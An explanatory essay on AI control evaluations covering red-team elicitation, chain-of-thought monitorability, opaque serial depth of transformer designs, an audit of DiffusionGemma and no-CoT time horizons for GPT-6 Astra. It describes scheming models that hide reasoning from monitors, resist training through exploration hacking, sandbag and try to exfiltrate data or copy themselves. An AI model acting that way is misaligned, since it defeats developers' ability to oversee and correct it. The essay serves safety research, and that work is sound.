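# Red-team elicitation in control evaluations of AI models whose reasoning cannot be read

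## What a control evaluation assumes about its red team

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that deals with models whose aims may differ from those of their developers. Its basic standard, set out by the non-profit Redwood Research in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, is that a developer's safety measures should prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if the model is misaligned and deliberately tries to get around them. A control evaluation tests whether a given set of safeguards meets that standard. *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, says such evaluations should provide evidence that a model could not cause catastrophic harm even if it were scheming. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines scheming as pursuing misaligned goals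 covertly and strategically.

In a control evaluation, a blue team designs the safeguards and argues that they will work. A red team, made up of people with their tools and trained models, stands in for the hostile model and tries to cause a simulated harm despite the safeguards. *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, considers an AI agent that a company uses internally and that might send sensitive data out. The red team builds models to do this in a test environment that stands in for the real workplace. The argument that the agent is safe to deploy depends on several claims, the first of which is that the red team has adequately elicited the model's ability to do the harm.

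A control evaluation needs an attacker whose hostility is not in doubt, so people have to supply one. Watching the model work under test conditions isn't enough, because a harmless model would do nothing wrong and the safeguards would face no challenge. A scheming model that recognised the test would also do nothing wrong, and the two records would look the same. Recognising a test may not be hard. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals*, an essay that applies the two-team method to testing itself, treats it as pattern recognition that may take little step-by-step reasoning. Supplying a hostile attacker doesn't commit anyone to the view that the model is hostile. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), that the adversarial frame is at least partly a matter of method, and that his best guess was that models would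 not turn out to be schemers.

Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* explains that the human red team draws up the plan, with plenty of time and practice, but the model must produce the actions itself, on particular tasks that the red team has not seen. The result therefore depends on how good the plan is and how well the model carries it out.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Red teams can do this with instructions and tools, or by training the model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trainers give the model examples of the output they want and adjust it to produce similar output. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

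### A lower bound that has to serve as an upper bound

Suppose the red team's score is the share of trials in which the simulated harm gets past the safeguards. Write v(s) for the chance that a strategy s succeeds, counting both the plan and its execution, and v* for the highest value that any strategy could reach. The red team tries some strategies and reports the best score among them, r. Left to itself, the model would find and carry out some strategy of its own, with a chance of success m. Then:

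r ≤ v* and m ≤ v*

Both numbers lie under the same ceiling, and nothing so far puts one above the other. What the red team has established is a lower bound on what is possible: harm can get through at least r of the time. A developer deciding whether to deploy the model needs something else, an upper bound on what this model would achieve if it tried. The step from one to the other is the competitiveness assumption, the premise that the red team's best strategy is at least as good as the one the model would find for itself:

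r ≥ m

Grant it, and the measured number caps the unmeasured one. Without it, a low r may mean only that the red team was weak.

Suppose a developer is willing to accept a success rate of up to 15% for a hostile model. After a month of work, the red team's best strategy succeeds in 10% of trials, so the developer deploys the model. But a hostile model choosing its own strategy would have succeeded 25% of the time. Running ten thousand trials instead of a hundred would not have exposed the error, because the extra trials would only have given a more precise estimate of the red team's success rate.

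The error also passes straight into any wider estimate of risk. Balesni and colleagues break the risk from scheming into the chance that the model can scheme, the chance that it will if it can, and the chance that it then causes an unacceptable outcome. A control evaluation bears on the last of these. If the developer in the example puts the first two together at one in five, the total comes to 2% with the red team's figure and 5% with the model's own. (They warn that current methods would very likely give miscalibrated numbers here, so the decomposition is better used to see where an error enters than to compute a risk.)

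A high score is easier to interpret. If the red team had reached 40%, the developer would know that a way through the safeguards exists, without assuming anything about competitiveness. The model might not have found it, though, so the score may well overstate what the model would have achieved. Redwood Research points out that an evaluation can overestimate ability by teaching the model new skills while measuring existing ones, and can underestimate it when the model hides what it can do. An overestimate wastes money and loses useful work, because the developer adds unnecessary safeguards or holds the model back. An underestimate leaves people exposed to a danger that the developer believes it has ruled out. The condition r ≥ m excludes only underestimates.

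Balesni and colleagues ask for slightly more than the inequality, namely that the red team be more capable than the model at subverting the safeguards. They know of no strategy for reliably demonstrating this, and they doubt that the condition can be met at all for sufficiently capable systems. They do give reasons to find it plausible for now. A red team can learn from failed attempts, while a model that fails will probably be caught. The red team can also know things about the company's security that the model doesn't, use tools that the model lacks, and call on weaker AI systems that the developer already trusts.

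Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt made much the same case on AXRP. The red team is a whole research group that can take notes and run experiments, and the model has to do better on its first openly bad action than that group did after many tries. The argument is reasonable, but it compares the two sides' resources without measuring either side, and it works only if the model's advantage in raw, one-shot thinking is modest. Current evaluations also rely heavily on human judgement. AISI acknowledges that they mostly use models steered by prompts and surrounding software, and so depend on researchers correctly identifying the most effective strategies. It suggests training the attacking models with RL as a partial remedy.

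### Matching the model's elicitation of itself

In the discussion under *On requiring very good capability evaluations*, an essay critical of parts of the control approach, one commenter asked how anyone could trust red-teaming to have caught everything when nobody understands the capability in question. Greenblatt replied that good capability evaluation is necessary, but that the bar for "good" is lower than people think. The red team has to compete with self-elicitation, which is how well the model can do when it is really trying but has had no practice at the task.

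The difference matters because a model may have abilities that nobody, including the model itself, can use yet. Suppose a method invented five years from now would raise the success rate of the model in the example to 60%. The red team would need to reach 60% to match every possible method, but only 25% to satisfy r ≥ m. Greenblatt notes that the model is also at a disadvantage because it has to act without making its wrongdoing obvious and may not be able to write out its reasoning first. People disagree about how much a single missed strategy matters, which depends partly on how general the safeguards are.

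Greenblatt's point seems right, and it removes an impossible demand, but it doesn't settle how demanding the remaining standard is. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* defines what a model "truly has" by self-elicitation but concedes that this is hard to measure, because researchers understand little about how models know their own abilities and future models will probably be better at using that knowledge. The example could state 25% because the number was made up, but in a real evaluation m is never given.

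A red team could try to estimate m without reaching it. *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, an essay sceptical of the control approach, accepts that a red team need not elicit the model's ability to subvert safeguards if it can predict that ability well. But it adds that predictions this good do not currently exist, and that confidence will be hard to gain without a better understanding of how elicitation works, especially for tasks with no clear measure of success. Greenblatt similarly thinks elicitation difficulties will probably be the main technical problem with control evaluations, though probably not with control as a whole.

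### What readable reasoning gave the red team

Red teams for models that think in words have had help from the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before or between its actions. The original technique was to prompt a model to think out loud, but developers now train reasoning models to do it at length, typically with RL that scores only the final result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that the CoT can therefore contain things that training discourages in the final output, including an intention to misbehave. The paper is mainly about monitoring, but what it describes is useful to a red team in at least three ways.

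The red team can build on ideas in the model's written reasoning. A model may sketch an approach in two lines and then carry it out badly, and a red team with a month to work can develop the sketch. If the model's best strategy appears somewhere in its reasoning, the red team can test and improve it, and r will be at least about as high as m as long as the execution is sound.

Readable reasoning is also evidence of whether the model was trying. A score of 10% could come from a model that reached its limit, a model that held back, or a faulty test. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often state openly what they are doing, in phrases such as "Let's sabotage", and that reviewing the reasoning helps developers notice broken tools, memorised answers and models that know they are under evaluation. If a red team reads forty lines of a model struggling with a problem, it has some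 reason to believe that the low score reflects the model's ability.

The reasoning text also records options that the model considered and dropped, while the model's actions show only the option it chose. If the reasoning lists five approaches and the model pursues one, the red team learns of four more to test and why the model gave them up. A model that drops an approach because it expects to be caught might return to it under other conditions. The list also gives a rough idea of how widely the model searched, which no score can provide.

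Korbak and colleagues call written reasoning an incomplete representation of what happens inside the model and warn that it can look benign while the harmful part takes place in the model's internal activity. When the model did not need to write anything down, the absence of suspicious text is therefore weak evidence that nothing harmful took place. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, roughly whether a reader can follow the text, separately from coverage, roughly whether the text contains the reasoning that led to the answer. A reader can borrow an idea from a legible fragment but needs coverage to learn which options the model rejected, so the second use will probably suffer first when part of the reasoning is hidden.

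### How the red team can fall behind

In the invented example, the red team fell 15 points short of the model. Three threats could cause such a gap, and each needs a different check.

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numerical states, without putting the steps into words. All language models do some of this, and new designs could extend it, such as looped models, which run the same layers several times. Latent reasoning threatens both sides of the inequality. The red team can no longer read the model's ideas, signs of effort and rejected options, so r may fall, while the model gains time to plan unobserved, so m may rise. Greenblatt argued on AXRP that a model that thinks only briefly before writing has little time to find better strategies, and that the red team's position becomes more problematic the longer the model can think in ways people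 cannot interpret. In 2024 he put the chance of much more uninterpretable reasoning than models then showed at about 60%, and thought it should be possible to handle. Shlegeris added that such a model still cannot iterate.

Redwood Research's evaluations partly address this. They already assume, as a worst case, that the model can strategise without leaving a readable trace, and they have people do the strategising in its place. Redwood estimates that a very able person with some mathematics and game theory can often find a near-optimal strategy in under an hour for the kinds of safeguards it expects. If so, being unable to read the model's planning is less of a problem than one might fear. But the model still has to carry out the plan, and without readable reasoning it is harder to tell whether it did so as well as it could. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought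 Monitoring* (2025) accordingly lists methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities without a chain of thought as something researchers still need.

Training is the natural way to force a better performance, but a model can resist it by exploration hacking, which means consistently avoiding certain attempts. RL can strengthen only what the model attempts, so it has no effect on the behavior the model avoids. Researchers study this possibility in models they have trained to resist. In the example, r would stay at 10% through any amount of RL, even though the model would still have the ability behind the 25%. SFT does not depend on the model's own attempts, but it needs suitable examples. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* notes that people can write some to get RL started, but that these may not be representative if the model's own methods are far from human ones.

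When a model has an unspoken strategy that the red team does not think of, the shortfall is in the plan, which the red team has to supply. In that case r would be too low even if the model carried out its instructions perfectly, because r would be an accurate measure of the wrong strategy. *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* raises this possibility for research sabotage, where a monitor trained on human judgements may overlook whatever people overlook, and a human red team may fail to think of the same things.

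## How much reasoning the architecture can hide

A model's design limits how long it can reason without writing anything down, and a reviewer who knows the design can work out the limit before anyone runs a test. This limit is the model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent computation it can run before it must produce something readable. Each step in the chain needs the result of the step before it. Comparing a thousand options side by side takes a lot of computation but adds little depth, while developing one option, finding its flaw and repairing it takes several steps in a row.

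*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the most worrying tasks, such as setting up an unauthorised copy of the model inside the company, seem to need a lot of step-by-step thought. If a model's opaque serial depth is low, meaning its longest hidden chain of reasoning is short, it will probably have to do more of that thinking in text, where the red team can read it.

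### Counting steps in an ordinary transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and further arithmetic transforms the result. After the last layer, the model picks one new token, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

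Each new token carries information forward, and anyone can read it. The model also stores internal results in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every token. People can't read the cache directly, but in an ordinary transformer each layer looks up only the entries that the same layer stored for earlier tokens. A hidden chain of computation can therefore move up the stack of layers or across to a later token, but information can get from the top layer back to the bottom only through a written token. Although a thousand tokens of reasoning involve a thousand trips through the stack, no hidden chain among them is longer than one trip.

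Counting layers gives a rough idea of depth, but designers disagree about what a layer is. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, avoid the problem with a measure from complexity theory. They rewrite the network as a circuit of very simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers, and count the operations along the longest path. For a network that computes a function f:

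Depth(f) = the smallest value, over all reasonably sized circuits C that compute f, of the longest path through C

Taking the smallest value means a wasteful way of writing the same computation doesn't count as extra thinking. The size limit rules out a giant table of every possible input and answer, which would be very shallow. Nobody can find the minimum for a large model, but any circuit that computes f gives an upper bound.

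Most of the depth comes from addition. With two-input operations, adding eight numbers takes three rounds (eight become four, then two, then one), and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and a simple cut-off function. The second takes four steps, because it multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the cut-off. The output takes three steps, a multiplication and two rounds of addition. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

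The reviewer measures *opaque* serial depth by marking the points in the circuit that a person can read and finding the longest stretch between them. With tokens marked as readable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find an upper bound of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the four open Google models they examined, and 11,662 for the 27B version. Text length has little effect on the bound, which for the 1B model is 4,370 + 8·log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds eight steps. Their free software tool calculates a bound in seconds, but its result is about 28% higher than the one calculated by hand.

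Sheffield and colleagues give a formula that a reviewer can use on paper for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vectors, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. Sheffield and colleagues' own detailed count for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier figure for the same model, because they allow a single operation to include more computation. The absolute number therefore means little, and a reviewer should compare two models only when both have been counted the same way. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report their models' depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth.

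Ordinary transformers deepen slowly by this measure. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. By their count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

The measure depends on which points the reviewer marks as readable. Sheffield and colleagues set conditions that someone can check before training starts. The model must have first learned to produce material that people understand, such as text or code; it may output only tokens that got their meaning that way; and its developers must not have retrained or rebuilt it to use those tokens for another kind of data. RL doesn't affect the result, even if it makes the written reasoning illegible in practice. That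 makes the measure easy to apply, but a model with low depth could still write reasoning that no red team can follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest testing directly whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the marked points alone.

### Designs that lengthen the hidden chain

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, sends each token through the same layers several times before producing any output. Suppose one model runs 60 layers once each, and another runs a block of 20 layers four times. If both use vectors of 4,096 numbers and texts of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps per layer. The 60-layer model has a depth of 60 × 82 = 4,920. The looped model has only 20 distinct layers but makes 80 layer passes, so its depth is 80 × 82 = 6,560, a third more.

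The best-known looped research model is Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (Arike, 2026) reports that Huginn's developers trained it mostly at around 32 loops and only rarely at 64, then ran it at 64. At 64 loops, the 20-layer block in the example would reach a depth of about 105,000. Most later models have looped less. According to a literature summary that Arike had an AI model write, Ouro used four loops and Loopie, the largest looped model in that literature, uses two.

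Other designs feed the model's final internal vector back in at the bottom, in place of a written token. Researchers call it neuralese when internal states carry the reasoning from step to step like this. Meta's COCONUT is an early version. Each step adds a full pass through the layers, so a thousand steps multiply the depth by a thousand. Sheffield and colleagues treat blends of several token vectors the same way, along with made-up tokens that have no meaning in any human language. Memory has a similar effect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that if a model can store internal vectors, read them in a later session, work on them and store them again, the depth has no limit in terms of the model's size or the length of its text.

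Some recurrent designs add much less depth than the word "recurrent" suggests. Mamba models normally carry an internal state from token to token, but the same calculation can run in parallel with only moderate extra depth, and the definition uses the shallowest circuit. Training a model to fold several written steps into a single pass adds no depth, because the pass stays the same length, but it may leave the red team less to read.

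The table applies the formula to the invented models. The figures are rough and omit small extras such as the final choice of a token.

| Design | Longest hidden chain |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, used once per token | 4,920 |
| 20-layer block, 4 loops | 6,560 |
| 20-layer block, 64 loops | about 105,000 |
| 60 layers, 48 rounds of text diffusion, unreadable vectors between rounds | about 236,000 |
| 60 layers, final vector fed back for 1,000 steps | about 4.9 million |
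| 20-layer block, 4 loops, cache shared between loops, 1,000 tokens | up to about 6.6 million |

The last row covers a looped model whose loops share one cache, which its designers might choose to save memory. If each loop kept a separate cache, a hidden chain of reasoning still couldn't move from a later loop to an earlier one. With a shared cache, the first loop on a new token could read what the fourth loop stored for the previous token. The chain could then continue through four more loops on each token until the end of the text, and the written tokens need not carry any of the reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues note that the Huginn paper proposes a shared cache, and that depth would then grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

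None of these counts measures how much a model can do with its depth. The 60-layer model has three times as many distinct layers as the looped one and may well do more in each step. Depth also excludes parallel work, and a model with long vectors can consider many things in a single step. It can also include steps that hardly matter. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, 12,200 of the counted steps come from a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers and contains nothing learned, which Sheffield and colleagues call a flaw in their definition. They also propose tracking the total amount of hidden computation separately, because when many copies of a model exchange internal vectors, depth may rise only a little while that total rises enormously.

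### The DiffusionGemma audit

A text diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in repeated rounds, rather than writing from left to right. If only tokens pass from one round to the next, each round ends in readable text, so the depth of unreadable computation is limited to a single round. DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, also passes a vector for each position. This vector is an average of the candidate tokens' vectors, weighted by probability, so it can carry information about several candidates while the text shows only one.

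In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) compared the transparency of DiffusionGemma with that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model, which has the same underlying design. Both models have 26 billion parameters and use only some of them for each token. Using Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software tool and a text length of 256,000 tokens, they found a depth of 21,235 for Gemma 4. If nobody can read what passes between rounds, DiffusionGemma's depth over the maximum of 48 rounds is 608,016, or 28.6 times Gemma 4's. If the states between rounds count as readable, only one round matters, and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

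The higher figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds. Engels and colleagues estimate that the usual depth may be about a third of that figure, which would be nine or ten times Gemma 4's. The tool also counts a sorting operation that only organises the work efficiently. Counting it probably explains why this Gemma 4 model scores higher than the 31-billion-parameter version, which scores 13,750, and it also makes the ratios approximate.

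Whether the right figure is 28.6 or 1.1 depends on whether people can read the vectors. Engels and colleagues tested this by limiting the information the vectors could carry. At each position, they kept only tokens with a probability of at least 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Scores on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks matched the unmodified model's. They also did so when only the eight most likely tokens were kept.

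Engels and colleagues then checked what the surviving tokens were, using 800 prompts from real conversations. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% were recognisable even in the first rounds, meaning that they matched or resembled the word that finally appeared at or near that position. The model was therefore mostly guessing its own final text. Fewer tokens were recognisable under the top-eight rule, because late in the process the model is often nearly certain of one token and the other seven are close to noise. Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that such tokens carry hidden reasoning.

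The monitorability tests came from a suite by Guan and colleagues, in which a monitor reads the model's reasoning and answer and has to infer something about how the model reached that answer. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to the question, and the monitor has to notice its influence. In others, any correct solution must use a known theorem, and the monitor has to find it. DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. Its written reasoning was shorter, which made monitoring harder in earlier work, so the comparison may understate its transparency.

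The result is narrower than it seems. Engels and colleagues dropped five of the hint-based datasets because at least one of the models reacted too little to the change. The only open test for misbehaviour allowed no comparison because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it. The answers also spanned many blocks of text, which DiffusionGemma writes one after another like an ordinary model. Nobody tested reasoning that fits inside a single block, where the unusual design matters most.

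Case studies by Engels and colleagues show that the model can revise earlier text in a block after filling in later text. Asked to continue a number sequence and replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold", the model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and put in "Gold" only once those numbers had settled. A red team that read only the finished text would have missed the 3, which was necessary to the calculation, though in this case it was visible between rounds. Asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to come before the reasoning, the model first wrote 9 and changed it to 8 after filling in the explanation below. Engels and colleagues also looked for cases where the model held two sequences with quite different meanings at once, and found no convincing evidence of any.

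The audit is meant as a template because its reassuring result may not hold for later models. The result depends on how Google DeepMind trained this model, especially on a design that pushes the vectors towards those of real words. Heavy RL, larger blocks or another design could make the vectors much harder to read. But the method should carry over to most new designs. Evaluators count the depth with and without the doubtful states marked as readable, reduce those states to words to see whether performance drops, check what the words are, and compare the model with an ordinary one from the same family on the monitoring tests.

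Under Sheffield and colleagues' rules, DiffusionGemma's vectors don't count as readable, whatever the tests find, because the model never learned them as human material. They consider this kind of interpretability work useful but doubt that it can fully replace written reasoning, and expect it to become less effective as models grow. Their caution seems like the right starting point for a control evaluation. The audit shows that DiffusionGemma can manage on benchmarks without the hidden part of its vectors, but a model trying to conceal its reasoning might use that part. Running the model permanently with the 3% cut-off would remove most of the hidden channel, although the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens could still carry information.

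### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September 2026. On 1 September, the technology publication *The Information* reported that the company had built it with recurrent depth. The claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responded with an expletive. Greenblatt, a co-author of the paper by Sheffield and colleagues, wrote that if true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

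Within hours, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of the computation graph of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that OpenAI cared deeply about being able to read its models' reasoning, and that this ability was fragile and "trending in a negative direction" for reasons that didn't depend on architecture.

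Pachocki's figure is on the record. OpenAI also said in a blog post, quoted in Mint's *Caution*, that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model. Sheffield and colleagues read OpenAI's documentation as showing a substantial drop. They say the cause is unclear, but that greater depth could be a significant part of it.

The claim that Astra uses looping rests on the press report. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny it and that OpenAI, when asked for details, referred him to Pachocki's post. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, treats the looping as a fact and writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its extent, but the sentences he quotes from Pachocki don't fully support this. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still referred to "architecture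 rumors" on 9 September. The number of loops is unknown, though Arike guesses three or four, working backwards from Pachocki's figure.

There is a good case that modest looping changes little. Arike relays the argument that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model used once, and suspects that it is slightly easier, because repeating the same weights restricts what the model can compute. If developers could have reached the same depth by stacking more layers, the red team faces the same problem as with a larger ordinary model. The low loop counts of Ouro and Loopie also suggest that more loops may not be worthwhile, though those models are far smaller than Astra.

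Greenblatt replied that a low depth today could be an adjustable setting. He asked whether OpenAI could run the same model with many more loops, perhaps after a tiny amount of further training, and whether the design made it natural to add far more in the next model. Stacking layers doesn't allow this, because it slows training and fixes the depth in advance. A red team that tests a model at four loops has measured r only for that setting. If the developer later runs the same model at sixteen loops, m may rise, and the old score is no longer an upper bound on it.

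In Kahn's account, Kokotajlo told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", other companies might, and urged him to lead work on a common standard with careful technical specifications. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research similarly asks companies to share evidence of how design and training affect people's ability to read a model's reasoning.

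Pachocki's figure also doesn't establish how much depth increased. Outsiders don't know GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced. Even a doubling would be several years' growth in one step at the slow rate they describe.

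The shared cache is a more serious gap because it could make the reassurance almost meaningless. "Depth of the computation graph" might refer to the computation behind one token or to the longest hidden chain across a whole answer. If Astra loops and its loops share a cache, the depth per token could stay within a factor of two of GPT-4's while the hidden chain grew with every token. Nothing public shows that Astra works this way, and if Pachocki meant the whole answer, his statement rules it out. A reviewer would need to ask which depth he meant and how the cache works. Tests of what Astra can do without written reasoning give some indirect evidence.

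Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had been asking experts in circuit complexity about the question, objected to the whole style of argument. He reported that the experts agreed a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds is "a fake bound". Arike takes him to mean hundreds of layers. By contrast, an older proposal by the researcher Fabien Roger allows a model hidden chains of up to 100,000 operations, about 250 times the length he estimated for GPT-3, and still counts it as relying mainly on text.

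Irving's objection is strong, because the theory concerns what happens as problems grow without limit and gives no depth at which a particular plan becomes impossible. Depth is better suited to comparing designs and catching sudden jumps. A reviewer can use it to reject a claim that a new model must write out as much of its reasoning as the old one did, but a low depth doesn't prove that the model can't work out a way around a given set of safeguards without writing out its reasoning.

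## Measuring what the model can do without written reasoning

Opaque serial depth limits how long a model can reason out of sight, but it does not determine what the model can accomplish within that limit. Researchers can test this directly by making the model answer immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT), and seeing how hard the problems can get before it fails. They compare different kinds of problems by how long a person would need to solve them. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the human working time of tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate without written reasoning.

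### Fitting a time horizon

*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, applied the measure to 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks require a single-token answer, so the model has no room to work anything out in the answer itself. The problems include arithmetic, school exam questions, chess puzzles, sudoku and short pieces of code, each with an estimate of how long a person would take.

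Success falls as human time rises, and the researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Every benchmark gets equal weight, so one with 5,000 questions counts no more than one with 50. The researchers also correct for lucky guesses, so a raw score of 62.5% on four-option questions would count as 50%. To find the margin of error, they randomly resample the benchmarks and questions 10,000 times, allow for errors in the human times, and refit the curve each time.

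GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a very wide 95% interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Across the series of models, the horizon doubled about every 373 days. Based on this trend, the researchers' median forecast was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

### A test that Astra outgrew

The same team ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks in September 2026 and published the results as *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of them. It scored at least 98% on ten, where GPT-5.5 had managed that on four. Some of the scores:

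| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder set) | 1% | 55% |
| Open-ended strategic scheming | 36% | 85% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

Many of the largest gains came on tasks in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. In the look-up task, for example, which requires following a chain of references, Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten links. A deeper network would produce this pattern, so the scores fit the press report that Astra loops its layers. But better training could also produce it, and sudoku, which also takes step-by-step work, hardly improved, so the scores are weak evidence about how OpenAI built the model.

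Such high scores also made the measurement unreliable. Finding the halfway point of a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, and Astra didn't fail often enough on the longer tasks. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no upper bound on the margin of error. The team therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes.

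The size of the drop depends on how many benchmarks one invents. The table gives the median over the random redraws, which differs somewhat from the single best fit.

| Invented benchmarks, all scored zero | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| One, at 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
| Three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
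| Ten, from 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Twenty, from 1 hour upwards | 13 minutes | 6 to 28 minutes |

The team's published estimate is 8 minutes to 1 hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter asked what evidence justified the invented zeros, given that the fitted curve didn't predict them. The reply was that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it would be surprising if it could do 32-hour tasks without written reasoning, but that the method was "not super principled".

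The lower end of the estimate is better supported than the upper end. When the team excluded the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied, without inventing any data, the horizon was still 9.2 minutes, which they think is probably too low. The upper end comes almost entirely from the assumption. This is awkward for a control evaluation, which depends on an estimate of the most a model might do unseen.

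An appendix to the estimate points to a much lower number. Sixteen benchmarks each gave a usable horizon, with a median of two to three minutes, which the appendix suggests comparing with GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes. That comparison would show no progress by Astra, but it leaves out most of the improvement because the sixteen exclude every benchmark that was too easy for Astra to give a measurable horizon.

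In a separate test on competition mathematics, AISI measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. *Think Fast* reported 24 minutes for competition mathematics alone, with an interval of 17 to 41 minutes, so the two tests agree well on that subject. They are less informative about other subjects, because Astra's horizons on individual benchmarks ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage in another agent's actions.

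A model can also succeed at tasks longer than its horizon. In the fit with ten invented benchmarks (h = 18.7 minutes, k = 0.554), Astra's predicted success is 80% at a minute and a half, 50% at the horizon, and about 34% at one hour. A developer who would be alarmed by a hostile model succeeding one time in three therefore has to worry about tasks well beyond the horizon.

### How far this ran ahead of the forecast

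The forecast was 7 minutes by 2028. If that means the start of 2028, the date was 485 days away when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At one doubling every 373 days, that is 1.3 doublings, so the trend value for the release date was:

7 / 2^1.3 ≈ 2.8 minutes

An estimate of 15 to 40 minutes is about 5 to 14 times that value, or 2.4 to 3.8 doublings, which would have taken roughly two and a half to four years at the old pace. Even at 8 minutes, the bottom of the wider range, Astra would have been about eighteen months ahead of the trend. The middle of the likely range is close to what the team had expected models to reach by the end of the decade.

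The size of Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain because both estimates are imprecise. GPT-5.5's interval reached 62 minutes, above the whole range given for Astra. The team also used a new prompt for Astra that was better at getting immediate answers, and didn't rerun the older models with it. They doubt that this matters much, but if the new prompt would have helped GPT-5.5 too, part of the lead comes from better elicitation.

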